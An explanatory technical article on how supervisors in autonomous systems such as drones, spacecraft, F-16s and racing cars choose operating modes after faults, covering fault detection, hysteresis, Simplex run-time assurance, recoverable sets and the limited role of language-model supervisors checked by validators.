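# Choosing operating modes after faults in autonomous systems, and when to trust a language model's choice

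## Operating modes, faults and the supervisor that chooses between them

An autonomous system, such as a drone, a spacecraft, a driverless car or a chemical plant running overnight, works without a person operating it from moment to moment. When part of it breaks, the system can carry on, carry on with reduced capability, try to repair itself, abandon the job or hand over to a person. Engineers assign that choice to a supervisor, a layer above the controllers that do the steering or hold the temperature. The supervisor selects an operating mode, a named configuration that fixes which functions run, within what limits, and who or what is in control.

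Engineers also distinguish faults from failures, though they don't all define the terms the same way. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the international federation of control engineers (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. NASA's draft handbook on spacecraft fault management (2012) defines a failure as the unacceptable performance of an intended function, and a fault as the physical or logical cause that explains it. NASA's definitions are more useful here because the supervisor usually has evidence of the failure, or of its first symptoms, and has to infer the fault.

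### Five modes on one drone

Take a delivery drone, a four-rotor aircraft carrying a parcel to an address 4 km from its depot. It has two satellite-positioning receivers and a radio link to a remote pilot who looks after several flights at once. (The figures for this drone are illustrative.)

In normal mode, the drone flies the planned route at 15 metres a second and lowers the parcel at the address. If one receiver fails, it can still deliver in a degraded mode, meaning continued operation with reduced speed, range or function. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for grading how far people can trust robots, says such a mode should have an explicit capability boundary, and warns against treating it as normal operation with worse performance. "Stay below 8 metres a second and make no drops within 10 metres of a wall" is such a boundary because software can check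 it, whereas "fly more carefully" is too vague to check.

If both receivers lose their signal, the drone enters a recovery mode in which it hovers using its camera and motion sensors while it restarts the receivers. A recovery mode is temporary by definition, and it needs a limit because the machine could otherwise keep retrying until its battery is flat. *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a simple version for fixed-wing aircraft in the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. When the plane loses its radio signal, it first enters a short failsafe, in which it can circle in case the signal returns. If the loss persists, a long failsafe starts a more lasting action.

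In safe mode, the system abandons its mission and does only what it must to survive or avoid harm. For the drone, that means flying home or landing somewhere clear without delivering the parcel. NASA describes "safing" as a change of goal, in which the system gives up some objectives to preserve its assets. The last mode is manual override, in which the pilot's commands take precedence over the automation's.

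### The supervisor as a state machine

A state machine is a list of states and the permitted moves between them. Here the states are the five modes, and each move has a condition and a person or system with the authority to order it.

| From | To | Condition | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Degraded | One receiver fails, or the battery runs lower than planned | Supervisor or pilot |
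| Degraded | Normal | The cause has cleared by a margin | Supervisor |
| Normal or degraded | Recovery | The position estimate becomes invalid, with battery to spare | Supervisor |
| Recovery | Normal or degraded | The position estimate stays valid for 5 seconds | Supervisor |
| Recovery | Safe | 30 seconds pass without a valid position | Supervisor |
| Normal, degraded or recovery | Safe | The battery reaches the reserve for getting home, or a motor overheats | Supervisor or pilot |
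| Any other mode | Manual override | The pilot takes control over a working radio link | Pilot |
| Manual override | Safe | The radio link drops for more than 2 seconds | Supervisor |
| Manual override | Normal or degraded | The pilot hands control back and no alarm is active | Pilot |
| Safe | Normal | The drone has landed and a technician has inspected it | Technician |

The table also has no row that lets the supervisor go from safe mode back to the delivery while the drone is in the air, so it can't judge the flight unsafe and then resume the delivery ten seconds later. Only the pilot can resume the delivery in flight, by taking control and then handing it back once no alarm is active. Real systems also distinguish between transitions that someone commands and transitions the system makes on its own. In *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, Bajwa shows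 the mode diagram of LADEE, a small NASA lunar orbiter, which uses a different colour for each kind. She adds that mode definitions and transition paths often lead to lively debates between design teams. There are choices to make even about entering safe mode, which can happen with or without a reboot of the processor.

Designs differ in how much authority they give the person. On the ship in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a joystick override is always available and takes precedence over the autonomy. PX4, another open-source drone autopilot, gives the pilot less authority. Its *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* describes the pilot's selection as an "intended mode", which the failsafe logic can override. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes an inner and an outer boundary around the permitted airspace. If a pilot takes over after the drone crosses the inner boundary, crossing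 the outer one still triggers the automatic action. By default, though, most PX4 failsafes begin with a short hold so that the user can notice the problem and switch modes before the drone turns for home.

Handing over control is itself risky because a moving machine may lurch. The robot supervisor in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) therefore brings the system to a safe state before it switches between automatic and manual control. After a fault, it resets to the last known safe state, and the operator can then repeat the step or take over.

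### Noticing a fault, locating it, recovering from it

Fault detection, isolation and recovery is the sequence of noticing a fault, locating its cause and restoring acceptable operation.

To detect faults, the software predicts the drone's current position from its last position and commanded speed, then subtracts the receiver's reading. The difference is a residual, IFAC's term for a fault indicator that comes from comparing measurements with a model. A residual of half a metre is normal, but one of 12 metres needs explaining.

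Isolation means finding the part responsible. A bad receiver could produce those 12 metres, but so could a gust or a weak rotor. A second receiver helps, and PX4 has a check that flags two receivers whose positions differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. But a disagreement shows only that at least one receiver is wrong, and it takes another source to tell which. *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-size autonomous racing car that estimates its position by satellite and by laser scanner. The car's safety monitor orders an emergency stop when the residuals of both are critical, but not when only one is.

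Recovery may mean restarting the receiver, switching to the spare or settling for a lesser goal. The R in the usual abbreviation, FDIR, stands for "response" in NASA's draft, which distinguishes response from recovery. A failure response is meant to keep the system under control, while a failure recovery restores the functions the system needs for its original or revised goals. For the drone, hovering is the response and restarting the receiver is the recovery.

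The supervisor need not follow the order in the name and may protect the vehicle first and diagnose the fault afterwards. NASA wants a safing strategy to protect the vehicle from situations such as loss of power regardless of cause, even when engineers cannot think of a fault that would produce them. NASA also wants safe mode to keep working despite the fault that triggered it. For example, a drone that has lost its position can't fly home, so PX4 replaces the return with a landing that uses a local position estimate or, failing that, with a descent that needs no position estimate.

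### Sensor data, procedures and hard constraints

Sensor data is evidence about the state of the machine, and it can be wrong. The simplest use of it is a comparison with a fixed limit. NASA's *Limit Checker*, a flight-software component, does this for spacecraft telemetry, and a crossed limit can start a stored command script. Data can also be missing, which is easier to overlook. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs for the return trip. Without an estimate of remaining flight time this protection never triggers, and no warning appears. One cause is a battery capacity that nobody entered, which is how the setting starts out. (The plain battery-level failsafe still works.)

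Written procedures are instructions that people prepared in advance, such as checklists, operating manuals and the stored script. They record a good deal of experience, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

Hard safety constraints are limits that no mode decision may cross, regardless of the readings or the manual. In *OperAItor* (2026), a language-model system for chemical plants, protective interlocks take priority over the model's commands. These interlocks are automatic devices that block or force an action when the plant nears a dangerous condition.

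Distinguishing between readings, procedures and fixed constraints settles some arguments quickly. Suppose the drone's battery is low and the procedure is to return to the depot, but the direct route now crosses airspace that has just closed. Other readings might outweigh the battery reading, and the drone can land at another site instead of following the procedure, but it still can't enter the closed airspace.

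### When several alarms disagree

Faults often occur together, and each may trigger a different mode. The system usually enters the most protective of these modes. Shan and colleagues run three separate checks on their racing car, for sensor dropout, inconsistent speeds and large residuals. Each check produces one of three modes (Normal, Degradation or Emergency stop), and the car takes the most conservative. PX4 ranks its actions by severity, from a warning through hold, return and land to stopping the motors and terminating the flight. If a drone is set to return when it loses manual control and to land when it loses the ground-station link, it will land when it loses both.

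The rule makes sense because the checks monitor different things. For example, a working receiver is no evidence about the battery. The rule also lets engineers add a check without reworking the others, since a new check can only make the choice more cautious.

But it needs a ranking from less to more protective, and the most drastic action isn't always the safest. PX4's kill switch stops every motor, so a flying drone falls. Landing ranks above hovering but may be worse over a busy road. Stopping suits a ground vehicle much better, and ArduPilot's *Failsafes* for rovers include holding position when the radio link drops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists cases where an immediate stop can be unsafe, such as when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. An orbiter that shuts down its engine halfway through entering orbit may never get another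 chance, and NASA notes that such critical events usually require a fail-operational response (keep the function going) instead of a fail-safe one. The ranking therefore depends on the machine and the phase of its task.

### Filtering false alarms

Suppose the drone checks its position five times a second, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That is 18,000 checks and about 180 false alarms an hour. If each false alarm triggered safe mode, the drone would almost never complete a delivery.

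The standard remedy is to act only when the alarm persists. Requiring three alarms in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm at any given check to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 18,000 checks an hour, that comes to about one false alarm every 55 hours. But it also delays the response to a real fault. The third check comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and at 15 metres a second the drone covers 6 metres in that time. The delay can be longer if the fault shows up in only some of the checks.

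Designs measure persistence differently. In flight, PX4 acts on a disagreement between two receivers only after it has lasted 2 seconds. Shan and colleagues raise an alarm when a large enough share of the samples in a sliding window exceeds the limit, so one good sample doesn't reset it. Bajwa uses persistence both to filter out noise and to allow time for physical effects to travel through a system.

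This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but sensor errors often aren't. A satellite signal that bounces off a building may corrupt every reading for several seconds. If the overall false-alarm rate stays at 1% but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed immediately by another, the drone has about 36 separate bursts an hour, and 64% of them last for three checks or more. That makes 23 false triggers an hour, compared with 0.02 if the errors were independent. A longer filter helps only if it outlasts the typical burst, and a second receiver helps only if the same building doesn't corrupt its readings too. Bajwa reports a real case of false triggers, in which false positives caused by sensor noise put NASA's Kepler space telescope into safe mode multiple times.

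### Hysteresis, or making it harder to leave than to enter

Persistence does little about a reading that hovers around a threshold, and the mode change itself can keep the reading there. Suppose the drone enters degraded mode and slows down when its battery estimate drops below 30%. Slower flight puts less load on the battery, so the voltage recovers a little and the estimate climbs to 30.5%. The drone then speeds up, the load rises, the voltage sags, and the drone slows down again.

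Hysteresis breaks the loop by using a stricter threshold to leave a protective mode than to enter it. If the drone slows at 30% but speeds up only above 35%, a rebound of half a point won't make it speed up again. A minimum dwell time, the time a system must stay in one mode before it switches again, also limits repeated switching. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* also addresses the cause, with options to use sag-corrected voltage and to set how long the voltage must stay low before the failsafe triggers.

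Some protective modes have no exit threshold. Once PX4 has started a return because the estimated remaining flight time is too low, it doesn't cancel the return when the estimate improves. It also keeps a failed motor flagged until the drone shuts its motors down, because the reaction to the fault may stop the motor, and a stopped motor can look healthy again.

### How sure must the supervisor be?

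A supervisor can make two kinds of error. A needless switch is a move to a protective mode when continuing would have been safe, and a missed switch is a failure to move when continuing was unsafe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets two similar goals for contingency planning, which are to maintain safety and to avoid overly conservative behaviour. Decision theory can quantify the trade-off.

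Let *p* be the probability that continuing is unsafe, *L* the loss if the system continues when it is, and *A* the cost of a needless switch. Continuing has an expected cost of *pL*. Switching costs *A* only when it was needless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. Switching is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{A}{A+L}.$$

If a crash is assigned a loss of 100 and a needless return a loss of 5, the drone should turn back when the probability of a crash if it continues is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. This includes many cases where the drone is probably fine.

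This formula assumes that switching averts the whole loss. If an emergency landing in a truly unsafe situation still results in a loss of 60, switching averts only 40, and the threshold rises to 5/45, about 11%. This quantifies the stopping problem, because the more dangerous the protective mode is, the more evidence is needed to justify entering it.

A single alarm can still leave *p* low if faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present at one check in 10,000, and a real fault trips the check 90% of the time. With the 1% false-alarm rate from before, one alarm raises *p* to only 0.9%, well under the threshold. Two in a row raise it to about 45%, and three to nearly 99%, again if the errors are independent. Under the formula, the drone should act on the second alarm, but the formula only compares switching now with not switching at all. The drone could also wait 0.2 seconds for a third check.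 Whether it has time depends on what NASA calls the time to criticality, which is how long a failure's effects take to do irrevocable damage to an objective. For fast vehicles, the same limit is expressed as a recoverable set, the states from which a simple backup controller can still keep the vehicle within its safety limits.

### Why designers consider language models

The methods described so far work best on faults that somebody listed in advance. Zheng and colleagues call these "known unknowns" because designers know their form but not when they will occur or how likely they are. Suppose a strap works loose and the parcel starts to swing beneath the drone. All four motors draw unusual currents and the position residual grows, but no sensor measures the strap. The loading record has a note that the parcel was too big for its clamp. A table of thresholds has no entry for this fault, but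 a person who read the note alongside the sensor trends would probably guess the cause.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that fault recovery in process plants still relies heavily on human operators, especially for faults outside the predefined logic. The operators use knowledge scattered across piping diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and informal procedures. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes the same division of labour more generally, with automation running the system within its design conditions and a human intervening beyond them. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply, can take in sensor trends and documents together and propose a diagnosis or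 a mode. A language-model supervisor is a supervisor that uses a language model in this way.

Because of these drawbacks, few designers want the model to control the system directly. Vyas and colleagues warn that such models may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore an actuator's limits. In their design, the model only proposes actions, and a separate program, the validator, accepts or rejects each one before the system acts. The underwater vehicle software in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) calls the model only after detecting an anomaly. The ship in *Foundation models on the bridge* holds its position if the model's answer is late or malformed.

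Vyas and colleagues would also leave the language model out altogether when a rule base already covers the problem, when the machine must react within milliseconds, or when the possible faults are few enough for fixed logic. The swinging parcel is a fair candidate for a language model if the drone can hover for a minute while the model works, but a snapped rotor arm doesn't allow that much time.

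## Aircraft and racing cars: switching while recovery is still possible

A fast vehicle can be inside every safety limit and still be certain to crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time. A supervisor therefore has to switch modes while a simpler controller can still save the vehicle, rather than wait for it to cross a limit.

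Since the 1990s, control engineers have used a design called Simplex to switch controllers while recovery is still possible. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts. The primary controller operates the vehicle in normal mode. Its designers aim for speed or fuel economy, and it may contain bugs or a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The backup controller is simpler, and its designers have proved that it keeps the vehicle within its safety limits if it takes over in time. The supervisor, which the Simplex literature calls the decision module, monitors the vehicle's state and switches to the backup when the vehicle is about to leave the region the backup can handle.

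The attraction is that the proof has to cover only the backup controller and the supervisor. Hobbs and colleagues call the wider family of such designs run-time assurance, and point out that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat it when they change the primary controller. (Some designs in the family filter commands instead of switching controllers, which means that they alter the primary controller's command by as little as safety requires.)

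### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory article (Weber, 2024). Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern, except that the primary controller is a person.

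Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system projects the aircraft's path ahead and compares it with a profile of the terrain. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested it, says that recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the profile. An autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls at about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. On the F-35, a newer fighter, the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the terrain from a stored digital map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional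 report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The laboratory also says that recovery begins at the last instant. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an earlier trigger would cause many needless switches, taking control when the pilot was about to pull up anyway.

The pilot can fly manually again as soon as the jet is in safe airspace, according to *Auto-GCAS für F-35*, an article on the Swiss aviation site FliegerWeb. The pilot's best chance to keep control comes before the recovery. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) describes a system that alerts the pilot first and acts only if there is no response. A pilot who pulls up at the warning moves the predicted path off the terrain, so the recovery never starts. Pilots also check before a flight that the system is on, as Edwards Air Force Base reports, so the choice to fly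 with it is partly theirs. An override during the pull itself is harder to design, because a system meant for unconscious pilots can't treat every push on the stick as a command.

Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports that tests ending in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. It also reports that more than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016, and that the Arizona recovery was the fourth confirmed save. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has since credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Taiwan plans to fit the system to its whole F-16V fleet before the end of 2028, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will start installing it on two of its own aircraft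 types.

This is good evidence that the system saves lives, but weaker evidence of how often it fails. Even if the 1,670 test recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, that many without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 (at 95% confidence). A count of saves also doesn't show how often the system switched when it didn't need to.

### The recoverable set, and a car approaching a wall

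Control engineers call a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit now. The recoverable set contains only the admissible states from which the backup controller can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues' car is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The set depends on the backup controller as well as the vehicle, so a backup that can steer around a wall has a larger recoverable set than one that can only brake.

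Take a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres a second. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The supervisor checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the primary controller may do anything the car is capable of, including accelerating at 3 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

So at 20 m/s the car is recoverable if the wall is at least 40 m away. But a supervisor that waits for 40 m may miss the moment. If it finds the car at 40.5 m and does nothing, its next chance comes 0.1 seconds later, when the car has gone about 2 m further and can no longer stop. The supervisor has to assume the worst for one more period:

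1. During 0.1 seconds at full acceleration, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m.
2. Its speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s.
3. From that speed it needs 20.3² ÷ 10 = 41.209 m to stop.
4. The total is 2.015 + 41.209 = 43.224 m.

The supervisor must give control to the backup controller at once if a check finds the wall closer than about 43.2 m. At 43.3 m, the primary controller can keep control for one more period, and even if it accelerates as hard as possible, the car will still stop about 8 cm short of the wall.

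This rule is a forward switching condition: switch to the backup controller if one more period under the primary controller could take the vehicle out of the recoverable set. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, define it in this worst-case form. With speed *v*, braking *b*, greatest acceleration *a* and decision period *T*, the car must switch when its distance *d* from the wall satisfies

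$$d < \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)\left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right).$$

The first term is the stopping distance, and the second is the extra distance needed because the supervisor checks only every *T* seconds, which grows quickly with *T*. A supervisor that took 5 seconds to decide, as it might if it waited for a language model, would have to switch 260 m from the wall.

A reverse switching condition determines when the primary controller can take back control. Mehmood and colleagues use the same worst-case reasoning over several periods instead of one, which is a form of hysteresis. If the car's supervisor checks ten periods ahead, so that *T* is 1 second, a car at 20 m/s must be at least 74.4 m from the wall before the primary controller takes over again. The supervisor then won't need to intervene for at least a second, whatever the primary controller does.

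Braking alone hardly helps the car meet this condition. Under full braking, the distance to the wall shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance, so the margin stays at 3.2 m. The car passes the ten-period check only after it has slowed to about half a metre a second, a little over 3 m from the wall. If the obstacle is a lorry that drives off, the car returns to normal mode much sooner.

### Computing the set for a real vehicle

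The car needs only one formula because it has two numbers to track and one direction to move in. A real aircraft has a dozen or more, and they affect each other. One common approach borrows the idea of energy. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the vehicle is where it should be, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the backup controller is in charge. A simple choice is

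$$V(x) = x^{\top}Px,$$

where *x* lists the vehicle's deviations from its target (in position, speed, angle and so on) and *P* is a matrix that weights them. The states with *V* below 1 form an ellipsoid, an oval region in as many dimensions as there are deviations. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, explain how an optimiser can find the backup controller and *P* together, such that the ellipsoid fits within the safety limits and asks for no more than the actuators can deliver. Since *V* only falls, a vehicle that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside. At run time the supervisor computes *V* and switches as it nears 1. Engineers have designed automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16 in this way.

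The true recoverable set is rarely an oval, so the ellipsoid leaves out states that the backup controller could handle, and the supervisor switches earlier than it needs to. Reachability analysis can follow the true shape more closely. It computes every state that the vehicle could reach from a given group of starting states under the backup controller, and counts the group as recoverable if none of those states breaks a limit. This takes more computing time. The software also has to enclose curved shapes in simpler ones at each step, and these overestimates build up.

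Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, combine the two approaches for a small wheeled robot. At the design stage, they prove a core region with a Lyapunov-like method and extend it by reachability analysis, so the robot only has to do quick look-ups while it drives. Its decisions take 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of its control period.

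It is usually hard to tell how much a method leaves out, because nobody knows the exact set of states from which some controller could save the system. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built a two-dimensional example in which they could work out that set. Their first certified region covered about 40% of it, and enlarging and bending the region raised this to 83%.

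The set becomes more complicated when more than one vehicle is moving. Whether a drone can avoid a second drone depends on what the second one does, and they may have no way to agree on a manoeuvre. Mehmood and colleagues split each collision-avoidance constraint between two drones into halves, so that the pair is safe if each drone satisfies its own half. Supervisors within a single vehicle can also need to coordinate. Phan and colleagues describe a rover with separate Simplex supervisors for planning and navigation. When its battery runs low, the planner's backup controller sends it to the last charging station it passed. But only the navigator's backup controller is guaranteed to get it there on the remaining energy, so the two supervisors have to switch together.

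### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of proving the controller

Verifying the backup controller is often the hardest part, and for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics there may be no direct way to construct a verifiable one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for this proof by having the supervisor check a specific plan at every step.

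The primary controller proposes its next command. The backup controller, which can now be any kind of controller, including a neural network, extends that command into a complete plan that ends somewhere the vehicle can safely stay, such as stopped at the side of the road. The supervisor simulates the plan. If the vehicle's behaviour is uncertain, the supervisor computes all the states the plan could lead to. If the whole plan is safe, the supervisor stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the supervisor discards it and carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

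Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the primary controller commands acceleration. The backup controller proposes accelerating for 0.1 seconds, then braking until the car stops. This plan needs 43.2 m, so the supervisor accepts it. A tenth of a second later, the car is 43.0 m from the wall at 20.3 m/s, and the primary controller commands acceleration again. The new plan would need 44.5 m, so the supervisor rejects it and continues the old plan, whose next command is to brake. The car stops 1.8 m from the wall, even though neither controller has been formally verified.

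Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the supervisor never accepts an unsafe one. Even a supervisor that rejected every plan would satisfy this guarantee, so they add a second theorem. It shows that the primary controller keeps control throughout if it never makes a move that rules out recovery, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe plan. In one of their simulations, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle, and two of the aircraft collided. Under the Black-Box design, with the same kind of networks, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

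This approach requires more onboard computing, and Jäger and colleagues (2026) warn that checks of this kind can overrun on small processors. An overrun doesn't endanger the vehicle here, but each one takes control away from a primary controller that may have been working correctly.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these proofs are conditional. A Simplex guarantee depends on the vehicle behaving as modeled, within the range of disturbances the model allows, and on the sensors reporting the true state. It also depends on the supervisor and the backup controller running in every control period, with commands taking effect at the modeled times.

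Black-Box Simplex makes the same assumptions about the model and the sensors and depends on the model more directly, because the supervisor uses it to judge each plan. Its timing assumption is weaker, because the check can be late as long as the next command of the stored plan is on time.

In each case below, one assumption is wrong and the rest hold. The car is travelling at a steady 20 m/s, and the supervisor is set to switch at 43.2 m.

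| Wrong assumption | What is true instead | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A wet road cuts braking from 5 to 4 m/s² | 7.4 m/s |
| Sensors | The distance reading is 5 m too long | 4.2 m/s |
| Timing | The brakes come on half a second late | 8.2 m/s |

In all three cases the supervisor follows its rule and the car still crashes. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the vehicle deviates significantly from that model. The usual remedy is to plan for a range of conditions. If the designers assume that braking could be as weak as 4 m/s², the supervisor switches at 53.5 m, and on a dry road it brakes about 10 m earlier than necessary. Similarly, an error in the aircraft's position or in the stored terrain moves the point at which Auto GCAS starts the recovery.

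### Why switching can make two stable controllers unstable

A controller is stable if it brings the vehicle back towards its target after a disturbance. Switching between two controllers can be unstable even if each is stable on its own.

Switching between two controllers can make a car's error grow without limit, even if either controller alone would remove it. On a plot of the car's sideways error against its sideways speed, with the target at the centre, controller A moves the car's state inwards along a vertically stretched spiral. The distance from the centre triples in one quarter-turn, then falls in the next to slightly less than its starting value. Controller B's spiral is stretched horizontally. If the supervisor switches controllers after every quarter-turn, each time just before the distance would fall, the distance triples every quarter-turn.

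The standard cure is to make the system stay in each mode long enough for the reductions to win. Suppose each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which falls at a rate of at least λ while that controller is in charge, so that after *t* seconds it is at most $e^{-\lambda t}$ times its earlier value. At a switch, the new controller's function may be higher than the old one's by a factor of up to μ. After *N* switches in *t* seconds, the total change is at most $\mu^{N} e^{-\lambda t}$. The error dies away if the number of switches satisfies

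$$N \le N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau_a}, \qquad \tau_a > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}.$$

Here τₐ is the average dwell time, and N₀ is a fixed allowance for a few switches in quick succession. If a switch can quadruple the function and each controller reduces it at a rate of 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must be more than ln 4 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.8 seconds.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, apply dwell time in one direction only. Their delivery robot, which has to stay within a metre of its path on a 2 m pavement, can switch to its backup controller at any moment. It can return to its primary controller only after a set time in backup mode, and only if the next predicted state is safe. The switch to the backup controller must not be delayed, because waiting could cause the crash that the design is meant to prevent.

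The dwell-time condition assumes that both controllers are stable, but in Simplex nobody has shown this for the primary controller. The vehicle's safety still depends on the forward switching condition. A dwell time gives the backup controller time to settle the vehicle, so that it doesn't return to normal mode at the edge of the recoverable set.

### A racing car in the rain

Berrueta and colleagues tested a version of this design at the Putnam Park Road Course on a full-size, single-seat IndyNXT racing car that they had made autonomous. The car had two planners, one that followed an aggressive line through the corners and one that followed a conservative line. About ten times a second, each planner published a forecast of where it would take the car over the next 5 seconds.

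The certificate covers only the conservative planner. Around its line there is a tube of states from which the car's distance to the line, measured in suitably weighted units, shrinks exponentially at a rate γ. A disturbance pushes the car outwards at some rate of up to $\bar d$. At the edge of a tube of radius *r*, recovery pulls it back at a rate of γ*r*, so the car stays in the tube as long as

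$$\bar d \le \gamma r.$$

For the car, the tube is an ellipse in sideways error and its rate of change. The error can be up to 1.41 m if it is steady, or change at up to 0.82 m/s if the car is exactly on the line.

The supervisor switched planners before the car reached the edge of the tube. A handover takes about half a second, so the supervisor searched the aggressive planner's forecast for the first moment when a handover would be too late to keep the car inside. It then chose an earlier moment that balanced the car's error, the benefit of recovering and the jolt to the controls. To filter out false alarms, it acted only when successive forecasts predicted the violation in the same place.

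The trial took place in the rain, at up to 20 m/s, and the supervisor triggered eight recoveries in 30 minutes. In the one recovery for which Berrueta and colleagues give the timing, the forecast showed a violation in 1.68 seconds. The supervisor scheduled the switch in 0.75 seconds, 0.93 seconds before the predicted violation. At 20 m/s, the car covers nearly 19 m in those 0.93 seconds. The error peaked below 0.5 m and its rate below 0.5 m/s before both fell. Across all eight recoveries, the median sum of the error and its rate was 0.38 just before the switch and 0.04 afterwards.

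The trial shows that the calculations run fast enough on a real car, on a surface where models of tyre grip are poor, and that the car settled onto the conservative line each time. It doesn't show that the recoveries were necessary. Berrueta and colleagues report no run on the car without the supervisor, and in the recovery they describe, the car was never more than halfway to the limit of its tube, measured by the quantity that the supervisor monitored. Some of the eight switches may therefore have been unnecessary.

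Eight successes also cannot establish a failure rate. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a design that failed up to 31% of the time (at 95% confidence), and they all came from one car on one wet track. The theory covers only a single switch to the conservative line. The car must have gone back to the aggressive line between recoveries, but Berrueta and colleagues do not provide a certified rule for switching back, which they leave to future work.

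The researchers compared their method with others on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size. Their method and an established filter, which blends the commands of the two controllers, both reached the goal in all 20 trials. Their method took 22.5% less time, partly because it passed closer to the obstacle (its smallest clearance was 15 cm, against 23 cm for the filter). A simpler filter crashed in all 20 trials, but the researchers had set it to avoid a ball of 30 cm radius when the real obstacle was more than twice that size, so this result is little evidence about filters in general.

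### When the supervisor itself fails

Simplex protects a vehicle from faults in its primary controller. But Abdi and colleagues point out that the original design loses its guarantee if the operating system under the supervisor and backup controller crashes, however good the proofs are.

Mehmood and colleagues (2021) suggest running the unverified controllers on separate processors so that they can't crash a shared operating system. Abdi and colleagues keep everything on one processor and rely on restarting it quickly. In each control period, the backup controller runs first and puts its safe command in the output buffer. The primary controller runs next. The supervisor runs last and replaces the safe command with the primary controller's command only if that command passes its check. If the software crashes halfway through, the safe command is already in the buffer.

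They detect crashes with a watchdog, a hardware timer that reboots the computer unless the software resets it in time. Each critical task records its finish time in memory that survives a reboot. A small monitoring program resets the watchdog only if the latest finish times are on schedule. If the monitoring program crashes, nothing resets the timer, so the computer still reboots. The computer then reloads all its software from read-only memory, uses the records to identify unfinished tasks, and runs them again.

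This protects the vehicle only if the reboot and the repeated work fit into the time available. Abdi and colleagues give an example of three tasks that always meet their deadlines in normal operation. A single restart makes one of them late, even if the restart itself takes no time, because the processor has to repeat work it had nearly finished. They work out which schedules leave enough slack and compare them in a simulator, not on a vehicle.

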